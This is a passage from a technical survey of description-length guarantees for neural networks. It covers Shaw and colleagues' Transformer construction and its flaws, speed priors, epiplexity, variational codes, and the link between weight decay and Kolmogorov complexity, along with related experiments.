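Shaw and colleagues also state that, as both limits grow, the minimum codelength of any asymptotically optimal family converges to C(Y | X), up to an additive constant. The theorem requires one extra condition, and even with that condition, only half of it holds for every family. The checks below are original to this report.

The proof assumes that K_R falls to K as the resource limit R grows, but this can fail when inputs have no maximum length. Consider parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A short program computes it, so K(parity) is small. But a machine limited to 1,000 steps can't read past the thousandth symbol, and changing a later symbol changes the parity. Any other limit on steps fails in the same way on longer inputs, so K_R(parity) is infinite for every R.

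In practice the loss may be small, because a program can compute the parity of only the first t symbols. For inputs of up to a million symbols, we can set t to 2^20, and stating the exponent 20 takes about 10 bits. So on such data the limit of C_R exceeds C by at most about 10 bits plus a constant.

Still, no single constant is enough for inputs of every length. For example, the data could be all strings of up to n symbols, each labelled with its parity. A parity function whose confidence rises fast enough with string length can encode all the labels together in only a few bits, so C stays below some fixed number for every n. If the limit of C_R also stayed below a fixed number B, then for each n there would be a program of at most B bits, with some limit on its steps, that encoded all the labels in at most B bits. There are only finitely many programs that short, so one of them would have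 to succeed for arbitrarily large n. But that program reads only a fixed number of symbols. On longer strings it can predict parity no better than a fair coin, so the number of bits it needs for the labels grows without limit as n increases.

The simplest repair is to cap the input length. There are then finitely many inputs, so every program that halts on all of them has a longest running time, and K_R(f) reaches K(f) once the time and memory limits are large enough. Another repair is to apply those limits only to the inputs in Alice's list. Her program must still halt on all other inputs, and no algorithm can check this in general. Without that requirement, the minimum could fall far below C, as it does for the universal code when Alice may send programs that run forever on some inputs.

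The second difficulty is in the lower bound. The proof uses the fact that no two-part code beats C by more than a constant, applying it to each code M_R and then letting R grow. But the constant depends on the code, so it may grow with R, in which case the fact implies nothing about the limit.

A family can exploit this. For each k, let s_k(R) be the first string of 2^k bits that no program of fewer than 2^k bits prints within R steps (here R is just a number of steps). A program can find s_k(R) by trying all the shorter programs. As R grows, more strings drop out, until s_k(R) settles on a string s_k whose complexity is at least 2^k. The new family contains the Transformer family with all its weights halved and, for each k, a table with weight 2^(−k−1) that labels the inputs 1 to 2^k with the bits of s_k(R).

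Halving the weights adds only one bit, so the new family is still asymptotically optimal. For k = 20, the labels in s_20 eventually take just over 21 bits, while C is about a million bits. The difference grows with k, so no constant bounds it. If the set of inputs is bounded, we can use the bits of s_k as the digits of a coin's bias instead, and the difference still grows without limit.

Each code in the family is achievable, but each R supplies a little more information about which programs halt, and the limit contains all of it. In *Limit complexities revisited*, Bienvenu, Muchnik and colleagues (2008) prove a general version for strings. They take a universal prior for each whole number n, whose programs can use n, and find the lowest value that each string's probability keeps returning to as n grows. Up to a constant factor, these values form a universal prior for programs that can consult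 an oracle for the halting problem. No lower semicomputable prior dominates this oracle prior.

With bounded inputs, every asymptotically optimal family has a limit of at most C plus a constant. Equality holds for the Transformer family because its minimum is C_R, which is never less than C on the same reference machine. A learner who wants short codes needs only the upper bound, since families for which equality fails have shorter codes.

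The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and no computable rate exists. If a program could calculate from any dataset how large the limits must be to come within one bit of C, we could compute C that accurately by trying all programs within those limits. That accuracy is enough to carry out the search for a labelling with a large minimum, so the same contradiction would arise.

### From the theorem to real networks

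Shaw and colleagues give several reasons why their guarantee doesn't ensure good results in practice. Real models and datasets are finite, while the guarantee is asymptotic and includes a constant. For a network of fixed size, the guarantee also bounds the codelength of only some of the functions the network can compute, because it covers only functions that have a program within the time and memory limits.

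Imitating a Turing machine also makes poor use of a Transformer's ability to process many positions at once. Attention can average over 1,000 positions in a single layer, whereas the imitation needs at least 1,000 layers to read them. A function that a few ordinary layers could compute may therefore have no program within the limits. The prior in the construction also gives zero weight to any network that isn't an imitation, so a network trained in the usual way would almost certainly have an infinite codelength.

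For these reasons, Shaw and colleagues recommend more flexible priors. Any prior works if it gives the weights compiled from each program z a codelength of at most |z| plus a constant that depends on neither z nor R. Such a prior can also give short codes to networks that work in other ways. The compiled weights then only set an upper limit on the minimum codelength, in case the network finds nothing better.

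Even with a good prior, training still has to find the weights that minimise the codelength. The theorem covers the smallest codelength that any setting of the weights achieves, and a training method may stop at a much larger one.

### Making slow programs expensive

A fixed time limit excludes a program that runs one step too long but doesn't penalize one that finishes just in time. A speed prior instead reduces a program's weight gradually as its running time grows. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the first speed prior in 2002. In *The New AI*, he describes it as based on the fastest way of describing an object instead of the shortest. His argument for it assumes that a computer-like process generates the whole sequence of observations. He notes that this assumption is stronger than Solomonoff's, which allows the sequence to be partly random.

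Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, compare Schmidhuber's prior, S_Fast, with a variant of their own, S_Kt. The variant uses a cost that Levin proposed, the length of a program plus the logarithm of its running time t:

|p| + log₂ t.

S_Kt(x) is the sum of 2^(−|p|)/t over all programs p that print x, where t is the running time of p. Doubling a program's running time therefore halves its term in the sum, as does adding one bit to its length. Under S_Kt, all the strings that take more than a million steps to compute have a combined probability of at most one in a million. Schmidhuber's prior is, up to a constant factor, the same sum with 2^(−2|p|) in place of 2^(−|p|).

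Suppose two programs print the same string. One has 100 bits and takes 2^30 steps, and the other has 115 bits and takes 2^10 steps:

| Measure | 100 bits, 2^30 steps | 115 bits, 2^10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 100 | 115 |
| Length, with a limit of 2^20 steps | excluded | 115 |
| Cost in S_Kt | 130 | 125 |
| Cost in S_Fast | 230 | 240 |

S_Kt and the fixed limit favour the faster program, while S_Fast favours the shorter one despite its name.

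Both speed priors are computable, but their guarantees are weaker than that of Solomonoff's prior M. Let μ be a measure that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the string's length. For a string of n bits, the codelength under S_Kt exceeds the codelength under μ by at most a multiple of log₂ n plus a constant, while under M the excess is at most a constant. An excess of 3 log₂ n, for example, is about 30 bits when n is 1,000 and 60 bits when n is a million.

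For S_Fast, Filan and colleagues could prove only a bound of about twice the codelength under μ. The factor of two is harmless if μ predicts the sequence with certainty, because the codelength under μ is then zero. For a million tosses of a fair coin, the bound is about two million bits. Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast actually predicts partly random sequences less well than S_Kt.

The computations also remain very slow. Filan and colleagues give methods that approximate S_Fast in exponential time and S_Kt in doubly exponential time. No method can approximate either in polynomial time. If one could, a program could print the sequence from the diagonal argument, on which the predictor is always wrong, in polynomial time. That is impossible, because a predictor using either prior makes only about log n mistakes in n steps on any sequence that can be printed in polynomial time.

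Because speed priors are computable, Neth's dilemma about computable approximations applies to them too.

### Structure for an observer with limited time

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use a time limit for another purpose, to measure how much a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. As in algorithmic statistics, they separate regularity from noise, but their division depends on the time available.

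Their hypotheses are programs that can calculate the probability of any string of n bits, and draw random samples, within T(n) steps. For data X drawn from some distribution, they choose the program P that minimises

|P| + the expected value of −log₂ P(X).

The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity of X, and the expected codelength of the data is X's time-bounded entropy. Fair coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes their distribution. A simple repeating pattern has little of either.

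A time limit changes how much information pseudorandom data appear to contain. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that turns a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can reliably distinguish from coin tosses. Cryptographers believe that such generators exist. Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time could try all 2^256 seeds, and the output contains only 256 bits of information. Finzi and colleagues prove that for polynomial-time observers, the time-bounded entropy is nearly as large as for true coin tosses, and the epiplexity is close to a constant.

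Bounded complexity gives a different answer for the same string, at most 256 bits plus a constant. If Alice knows the seed, she can send it to Bob with the generator, and he can quickly reproduce the million bits. Bounded complexity limits how long Bob's program runs but ignores how long Alice would take to find it. Epiplexity avoids this problem because the program has to work well on average over all seeds, so it can't contain the one that produced this string. If X were always the same string, the program used for epiplexity could contain the seed too.

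More time never increases the total of epiplexity and entropy, but it can raise or lower either one. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict cellular automata, which are rows of binary cells updated at each step by a simple rule about each cell and its neighbours. Under one rule, rule 54, networks with little computing power had to learn about the moving patterns that the rule produces. With more computing power, they learned more of these patterns and the estimated epiplexity rose. Above a certain level of computing power, a network that could work through the intermediate steps did better, and the estimate dropped sharply, probably because this network had learned to apply the rule itself, which has a much shorter description.

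Epiplexity is an average over a distribution, so it does not provide the comparison on each individual dataset that universal two-part codes do. High epiplexity also does not guarantee good performance on any particular task. In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written either with the moves first or with the final position first. Putting the final position first gave higher epiplexity, and networks trained on that order were clearly better at judging who was ahead in a position but about equally good at chess puzzles. Finzi and colleagues stress that the structure a network learns may be irrelevant to a given task.

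Nobody can search all the programs within a realistic time limit, so the epiplexity of real data has to be estimated with neural networks. One estimate is the regret of a prequential code, which Yang and colleagues compared with generalisation. It is easy to calculate from an ordinary training run, but it isn't a strict upper bound on the length of a program for the network. The other estimate comes from a code in which a student network learns from samples that a teacher network generates. Alice needs bits only for the difference between the two networks' predictions. This code explicitly describes the student, but takes 2 to 10 times as long. The first estimate is usually several times larger than the second, though they tend to rank datasets similarly.

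Both estimates describe a training run after it has happened. Training by gradient descent needs a quantity that takes little computation on each small batch of data and whose slope shows how to adjust the weights. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither estimate naturally supplies one.

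## Can a neural network be trained on an objective with this guarantee?

Gradient descent changes a network's weights in many small steps, so it needs an objective that varies smoothly with the weights. The prior in Shaw and colleagues' first Transformer construction doesn't give one, because almost any small change to weights compiled from a program makes the codelength infinite. They therefore use variational codes, in which Alice describes a distribution over weight settings instead of a single setting.

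### Getting bits back

When 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses fit the labels equally well, a two-part code uses 10 bits to specify an arbitrary choice among them. Alice can recover these bits if she has something else to send Bob, such as a compressed photograph. She uses the next 10 bits of the photograph to choose the hypothesis, then sends the hypothesis and the labels as usual. Once Bob has the labels, he can repeat Alice's calculation, find the same 1,024 hypotheses and see which one she chose. This gives him 10 bits of the photograph that she no longer has to send. This is called the bits-back argument, which Shaw and colleagues take from a 1993 paper by Hinton and van Camp.

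In general, Alice draws the hypothesis from a distribution β, which she may fit to the data. Naming h costs −log₂ α(h) bits under the prior α, and Bob gets −log₂ β(h) bits back. The average difference is the relative entropy D(β‖α), so the codelength is

L_var(Y | X; β) = D(β‖α) + the average of −log₂ p(Y | X; h) over h drawn from β.

The first term is the cost of the model. It is low when the weights can vary a lot without spoiling the predictions.

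The second term has to average codelengths, not probabilities. Shaw and colleagues also write it as the negative logarithm of the average probability, as if the two were equal, but that formula can give lengths too short for any code to achieve. Suppose two hypotheses each have a prior weight of 1/2, and each predicts a different list of labels with certainty. The formula can then give each list a length of about 0.6 bits. This violates Kraft's inequality, since 2 · 2^(−0.6) is about 1.32, which is greater than 1.

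The correct sum is longer than the mixture code with the same prior by exactly the relative entropy between β and the posterior, so a variational code is never shorter than the mixture code. If Alice may put all the probability on one hypothesis, the minimum length of the variational code is never greater than that of the two-part code. Shaw and colleagues call a variational code quasi-universal if its minimum length is at most C(Y | X) plus a constant. Two quasi-universal codes can still differ by any number of bits. One that allows only single hypotheses can't beat C by more than a constant, while one that allows the exact posterior matches the mixture over all programs.

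### Two peaks for one bit

Shaw and colleagues make the codelength smooth by using a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped peaks, as the prior. Groups of weights share one mixture, whose peaks can move, widen or grow during training. Alice sends the peaks' final settings to Bob first.

A small example shows why the prior needs more than one peak. Alice wants to send Bob one random bit using a single weight. Bob reads the weight as 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. Her β is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

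Suppose the prior is a single bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Bob reads the bit more reliably when the ratio r = μ/σ is larger, but a β with that ratio needs at least ½ log₂(1 + r²) bits. If Alice uses one bit, Bob can read the weight correctly 95.8 per cent of the time. An error rate of one in a thousand requires 1.7 bits, and one in a million requires 2.3.

Now suppose the prior has two very narrow peaks of equal weight at −1 and 1. Alice uses the peak on the correct side as her β. The prior density there is half of β's, so the message takes log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and Bob almost never misreads it.

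The same calculation works for any group of weights that take only a few values. The best prior has a narrow peak at each value, weighted by the share of weights that have it. If 900 of 1,000 weights are 0 and the other 100 are 1, sending them all takes 469 bits. Such a prior favors reusing values, even if nobody chooses the values beforehand.

### The cost of a whole program

Suppose the Transformer that imitates the reference machine stores the program's bits in numbers that share a prior with narrow peaks at −1 and 1. If the program has 300 bits and there are 1,000 prompt tokens, β fixes the first 300 numbers, each of which adds one bit to the description length. The machine never reads the other 700, so β can leave them distributed as in the prior, which adds nothing.

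The remaining weights form the interpreter. They are the same for every program and every limit on time and memory, so sending them and the settings of the prior adds only a constant. A program z therefore takes |z| bits plus this constant to encode in total, which makes the family of codes asymptotically optimal. Unlike the prior in the first construction, this prior doesn't need a list of valid programs. It also gives every setting of the weights a positive density, as long as its peaks have some width.

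Shaw and colleagues also calculate how close more familiar compression methods come to this bound. Quantisation restricts the weights to a few values. Alice can also try different prompt lengths and send only the tokens she needs. In the table, l is the length of the program, S is the memory limit, which sets the maximum number of prompt tokens, and T is the limit on steps:

| Methods used | Upper bound on the model's codelength, up to a constant |
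|---|---|
| Quantisation, adjustable prompt length, shared layers | l + log₂ S |
| Adjustable prompt length, shared layers | a multiple of l, plus log₂ S |
| Shared layers | a multiple of S |
| None of these | a multiple of S plus a multiple of T |

With all three methods, a 300-bit program in a network with room for a million prompt tokens takes about 320 bits. The extra 20 bits specify the length of the prompt. This number grows with the network, so the code isn't asymptotically optimal, but the loss is small. Without quantisation or an adjustable prompt length, the bound is at least a million bits for the same program.

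A search over prompts made from two fixed tokens also reaches the bound in the first row, which Shaw and colleagues consider encouraging for methods that optimise prompts. Storing the program in the small network inside each layer works less well, because their construction needs a number of weights that grows with the square of the program's length, and standard low-rank compression doesn't remove the excess.

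### Parity from a random start

These bounds concern the best setting of the weights. To find out whether training reaches a good setting, Shaw and colleagues trained Transformers to compute parity on 100,000 strings of up to 20 symbols, then tested them on strings of 21 to 40. Ordinary Transformers often fit the short strings but fail on longer ones.

The networks had 42 layers, enough to process the longest strings one symbol per layer. Shaw and colleagues trained one network with the ordinary objective, which counts only the bits for the labels, and another with the variational objective. Both started from random weights. For comparison, they used the ALTA compiler to build a solution that goes through the string and flips a stored bit at every 1, and started a third network from its weights.

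| Starting weights | Objective | Cost of the model | Cost of the training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | not counted | 25 bits | 56.4% |
| Random | Variational | 2.8 million bits | 240 bits | 60.4% |
| Hand-built | Variational | 870 bits | 0 bits | 100% |

All three networks classified every training string correctly. But training on the variational objective from a random start gave a code about 3,000 times as long as the hand-built one, and much longer than the 100,000 bits Alice would need to send the 100,000 labels directly, without a model. Replacing Adam, the optimiser used in these runs, with plain stochastic gradient descent gave a code with 2.4 million bits for the model and 158,000 for the labels, and an accuracy of 49.6 per cent on the longer strings.

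The objective therefore ranks the hand-built solution far ahead of anything that training found, so the optimiser failed to find a better solution that existed. This doesn't prove that the objective's global minimiser would generalise. A rule that computes parity for the first 20 symbols and ignores the rest would fit the training data just as well, and the objective would rank it lower only if its description were longer. The 870-bit figure doesn't test the asymptotic theorem either, because the hand-built network doesn't use its prompt tokens or imitate a Turing machine.

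### When the peaks merge

Shaw and colleagues looked for the cause in a much smaller network, which had to copy four binary inputs to four outputs through 16 hidden units. A hand-built solution uses only the weight values 20, 0 and −10. The formula for shared values gives about 128 bits for sending all 148 weights exactly. The variational code needed only 99 bits, probably because many weights of the unused hidden units don't have to be exact.

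Shaw and colleagues trained the network from random weights with five weightings of the model's description length, but the shortest total they reached was 337 bits. At full weighting, the network took about 3 bits to describe and learned almost nothing, with an accuracy of 54 per cent. At a hundredth of that weighting, it copied the inputs perfectly and the total was 337 bits.

The learned prior collapsed to a single broad peak, whereas the hand-built solution had several narrow ones. A plausible reason is that random starting weights are spread out, so one broad peak describes them better than several narrow ones. Once the peaks have merged, a weight no longer saves bits by moving to a value that other weights share. Shaw and colleagues suggest looking for training procedures that prevent this collapse, or for other asymptotically optimal codes that are easier to minimise.

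### Small weights and short programs

Most networks are already trained with a simpler penalty called weight decay, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights and needs no peaks or random sampling. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves that this sum is closely related to program length for a certain kind of network.

The network is a looped Transformer, which applies the same layer again and again until it halts and gains one position of working memory at each step. It can therefore compute every computable function. Its weights have fixed precision, meaning that each is a whole multiple of some δ and none exceeds a fixed size. Let N(f) be the smallest possible sum of (w/δ)² over the weights w of a network that computes f. If all non-zero weights are δ or −δ, this is just the number of non-zero weights. Musat's theorem states that

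N(f) ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where the sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to one as K(f) grows. The theorem also holds for other powers of the weights, from the first power up.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Suppose the network has s non-zero weights. Any unit without a non-zero incoming weight is useless, so we can remove it, which leaves about s units at most. The program then lists the non-zero weights. It takes about log₂ s bits to say where each one is, and a number of bits proportional to N to give all their values. Adding a fixed simulator for looped Transformers gives

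K(f) ≤ N(f) log₂ N(f) + a multiple of N(f).

For 1,000 weights of size δ, encoding the locations takes about 10,000 bits. Musat also uses this description in the Occam bound to get a limit on test error that depends on the size of the weights, not their number.

The other half turns a program into a network. A non-zero weight of fixed precision can hold only a few bits in its value, but its position in a large matrix can hold many more. Musat stores a program of n bits in a square matrix whose entries are all 0 or δ. With about n/(log₂ n)² rows and n/log₂ n non-zero entries, the matrix has enough possible patterns to represent every program of that length.

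The network must also read its own matrix, using one pointer to a row and one to a column. The unit for row i takes the entry in the current column, adds δ if the row pointer is at i, subtracts δ, and outputs the result if it is positive. The output is δ only when the pointer is at row i and the entry there is δ. The pointers move through the matrix until all of it is in working memory, where a fixed interpreter decodes and runs the program. The pointers need a number of weights proportional to the number of rows, which becomes negligible compared with the number of non-zero entries in the matrix.

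The ratio approaches one very slowly in this construction. For a program of a million bits, n/log₂ n is about 50,000, but Musat's choice of matrix has about 375,000 non-zero entries. Even for a program of 10^12 bits, the matrix has more than twice n/log₂ n non-zero entries. The proof therefore implies little about networks of ordinary size, though a better matrix might need fewer entries.

### Calibrating weight decay

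A two-part code penalises a function by K(f), while weight decay penalises it by N(f), which is roughly K(f)/log₂ K(f). Musat corrects for the missing logarithm by setting the strength of the decay to log₂ B, where B is the smallest total codelength, C(Y | X), for the task. The penalty is then log₂ B times N(f), which is close to K(f) for a function whose complexity is close to B.

For example, suppose B is a million bits. The limiting formula gives a function of complexity 500,000 bits a penalty of about 526,000, and a function of complexity 1,000 bits a penalty of about 2,000. The second penalty is twice what it should be, but the error is tiny compared with B. Nobody knows B in advance, but a rough guess is enough because only its logarithm matters. Guessing two million changes the penalty by only 5 per cent.

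With this calibration, the function that minimises the training loss plus weight decay has a two-part codelength whose ratio to B tends to one. The theorem assumes that the complexity of the best function grows without limit, so it doesn't cover parity with more and more labels, where the best function stays simple.

### A ratio is weaker than a constant

Musat's ratio allows the excess to keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the total, whereas a universal two-part code limits the excess to an additive constant. For a function with a complexity of a million bits, one wasted bit per non-zero weight adds about 50,000 bits. This waste grows with the complexity, even though its share of the total shrinks.

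Because of the logarithm, we also can't interpret a fixed amount of weight decay as a prior. Such a prior would give each function f the weight b^(−N(f)) for some number b. There are nearly 2^K functions with complexity around K, but their weights shrink only as fast as b^(−K/log₂ K). Musat points out that the sum of the weights is infinite for every b, so by Kraft's inequality no code has lengths N(f) log₂ b.

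Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, show that whether a learner falls short of the minimum by a constant or by a ratio can matter for prediction. As in Poland and Hutter's results, the true distribution is on the learner's list and has prior weight w, but the learner no longer has to find the exact minimiser before each prediction. If its hypothesis always comes within c bits of the minimum, the expected total squared error is at most 336 · 2^c / w. For a shortfall of 10 bits, the bound is about 344,000/w. The bound is finite for every fixed c, but it would be far too large to be useful for a shortfall of millions of bits, like the one in the parity experiment.

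If the learner may instead exceed the minimum by a fixed percentage, the total error can be infinite. Suppose the true coin is fair and the learner accepts any code within 1 per cent of the shortest. Predicting heads with probability 0.55 takes only about 0.7 per cent more bits than predicting it with probability 0.5, so the learner can do so forever and be wrong by 0.05 on every toss. Musat's percentage shrinks to zero, so this example doesn't rule out a guarantee for weight decay. But the excess in bits may still grow without limit, and then Li and colleagues' positive result doesn't apply.

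They also prove that the learner can't safely count less than the hypothesis's full codelength. If each bit of the hypothesis counted as only 0.9 bits, a table of a million random coin tosses would count as about 900,000 bits. That is less than the million needed to encode the tosses with a fair-coin hypothesis, so the learner would choose the table and memorise noise.

### Random weights and the volume of good solutions

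Musat's theorem describes the smallest network for a function, which may be very different from a typical one. To see whether random networks favour short programs, Musat draws all the weights independently from the same distribution and increases the size of the network. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with small weight norms become vanishingly rare. If it approaches a finite value μ, almost no network prints anything. To print, a network needs a unit with a non-zero incoming weight and a non-zero weight to the output. In a network of d weights, the probability of this is at most μ²/d, so with an average of 100 non-zero weights among a million, at most 1 per cent of networks print anything. Musat leaves open whether random networks favour short programs in some other way when the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit.

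Singular learning theory relates description length to the volume of weight settings that predict almost equally well. If this volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ when we reduce the permitted error ε, λ is called the learning coefficient. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) construct a two-part code that gives shorter names to distributions with more volume. When the network can represent the true distribution, the code exceeds the ideal length for n examples by λ log n, minus a smaller term in log log n, plus a bounded amount. With λ = 50, going from a thousand examples to a million increases this excess by up to 500 bits, so the guarantee is weaker than that of a universal two-part code, whose excess is bounded by a constant. In the Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, Urdshals and colleagues found that models with higher estimated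 coefficients were generally harder to compress. The learning coefficient differs from Kolmogorov complexity. In the discussion of *Proof idea*, an online sketch of a link between the two, the author and a critic agree that program length gives at most an upper bound on the coefficient, since a network may have a simpler way to make the same predictions than running the program.

### Other attempts to train on codelength

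*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) compared a description-length penalty with weight decay. The experiments started from small recurrent networks that solved six formal-language tasks perfectly. The penalty encodes each weight as a fraction, so 1/10 takes fewer bits than the smaller number 1,117/50,000. Because this penalty has no usable gradient, the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to networks and keeps the better ones.

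The table gives the size of the final network and the percentage by which its loss on test strings exceeded the optimum:

| Penalty | Matched parentheses | Small fragment of English |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | 113 bits, 0.1% | 414 bits, 2.0% |
| Sum of absolute weights | 753 bits, 7.5% | 1,215 bits, 12.6% |
| Sum of squared weights | 1,140 bits, 10.7% | 1,330 bits, 21.0% |
| None, with a cap on size | 353 bits, 15.1% | 2,625 bits, 39.4% |

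When the network's structure was fixed and the algorithm could change only the weights, the differences were much smaller. For matched parentheses, the excess was 0.1 per cent with the description-length penalty and 1.2 per cent with a penalty on squared weights. Gradient descent with the standard penalties also moved networks away from perfect solutions.

These results don't contradict Musat's theorem. Abudy and colleagues point out that a small weight can carry a lot of information in its digits, and the fixed precision in Musat's networks rules this out. The theorem also describes the best possible network, whereas the experiments show what a search found. The perfect network for matched parentheses came from a genetic search with the description-length penalty, so such a search can succeed on a small problem. Scaling the search up to millions of weights would be much harder.

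Yang and colleagues use no separate penalty. They prove that prequential regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, but they measure that length with the distribution over weights that the training algorithm produces. This distribution needn't dominate any other, so a small regret doesn't provide the guarantee of a universal code.

Gradient descent has worked on a variational codelength in at least one case. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) presents CompressARC, a network of 76,000 weights for the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, which the solver must apply to a new grid. CompressARC starts from random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, for 2,000 steps, or about 20 minutes. With two guesses per puzzle, it solved 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles. A standard image network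 trained under the same restriction solved 0.75 per cent. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the competition built around these puzzles, calls CompressARC's generalisation remarkable for such a small network.

CompressARC turns a random input into a complete set of grids. Its loss is the relative entropy of that input's distribution from a fixed normal distribution, plus the number of bits needed to correct the colours in the known grids. The missing grid adds nothing to the loss, so the network can fill it in whichever way makes the rest easiest to describe. Liao and Gu built much of the necessary knowledge into the network by hand. For example, it treats a puzzle the same way if its colours are swapped or its grids are rotated.

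The loss in CompressARC's published algorithm includes no bits for the weights, which Alice would also have to send. Even at one bit each, the weights would take 76,000 bits, while eight uncompressed grids of the largest size, 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, take only about 24,000. CompressARC therefore shows that gradient descent can make good use of part of a codelength, but it doesn't minimise the length of a complete description, and its code isn't guaranteed to be universal.
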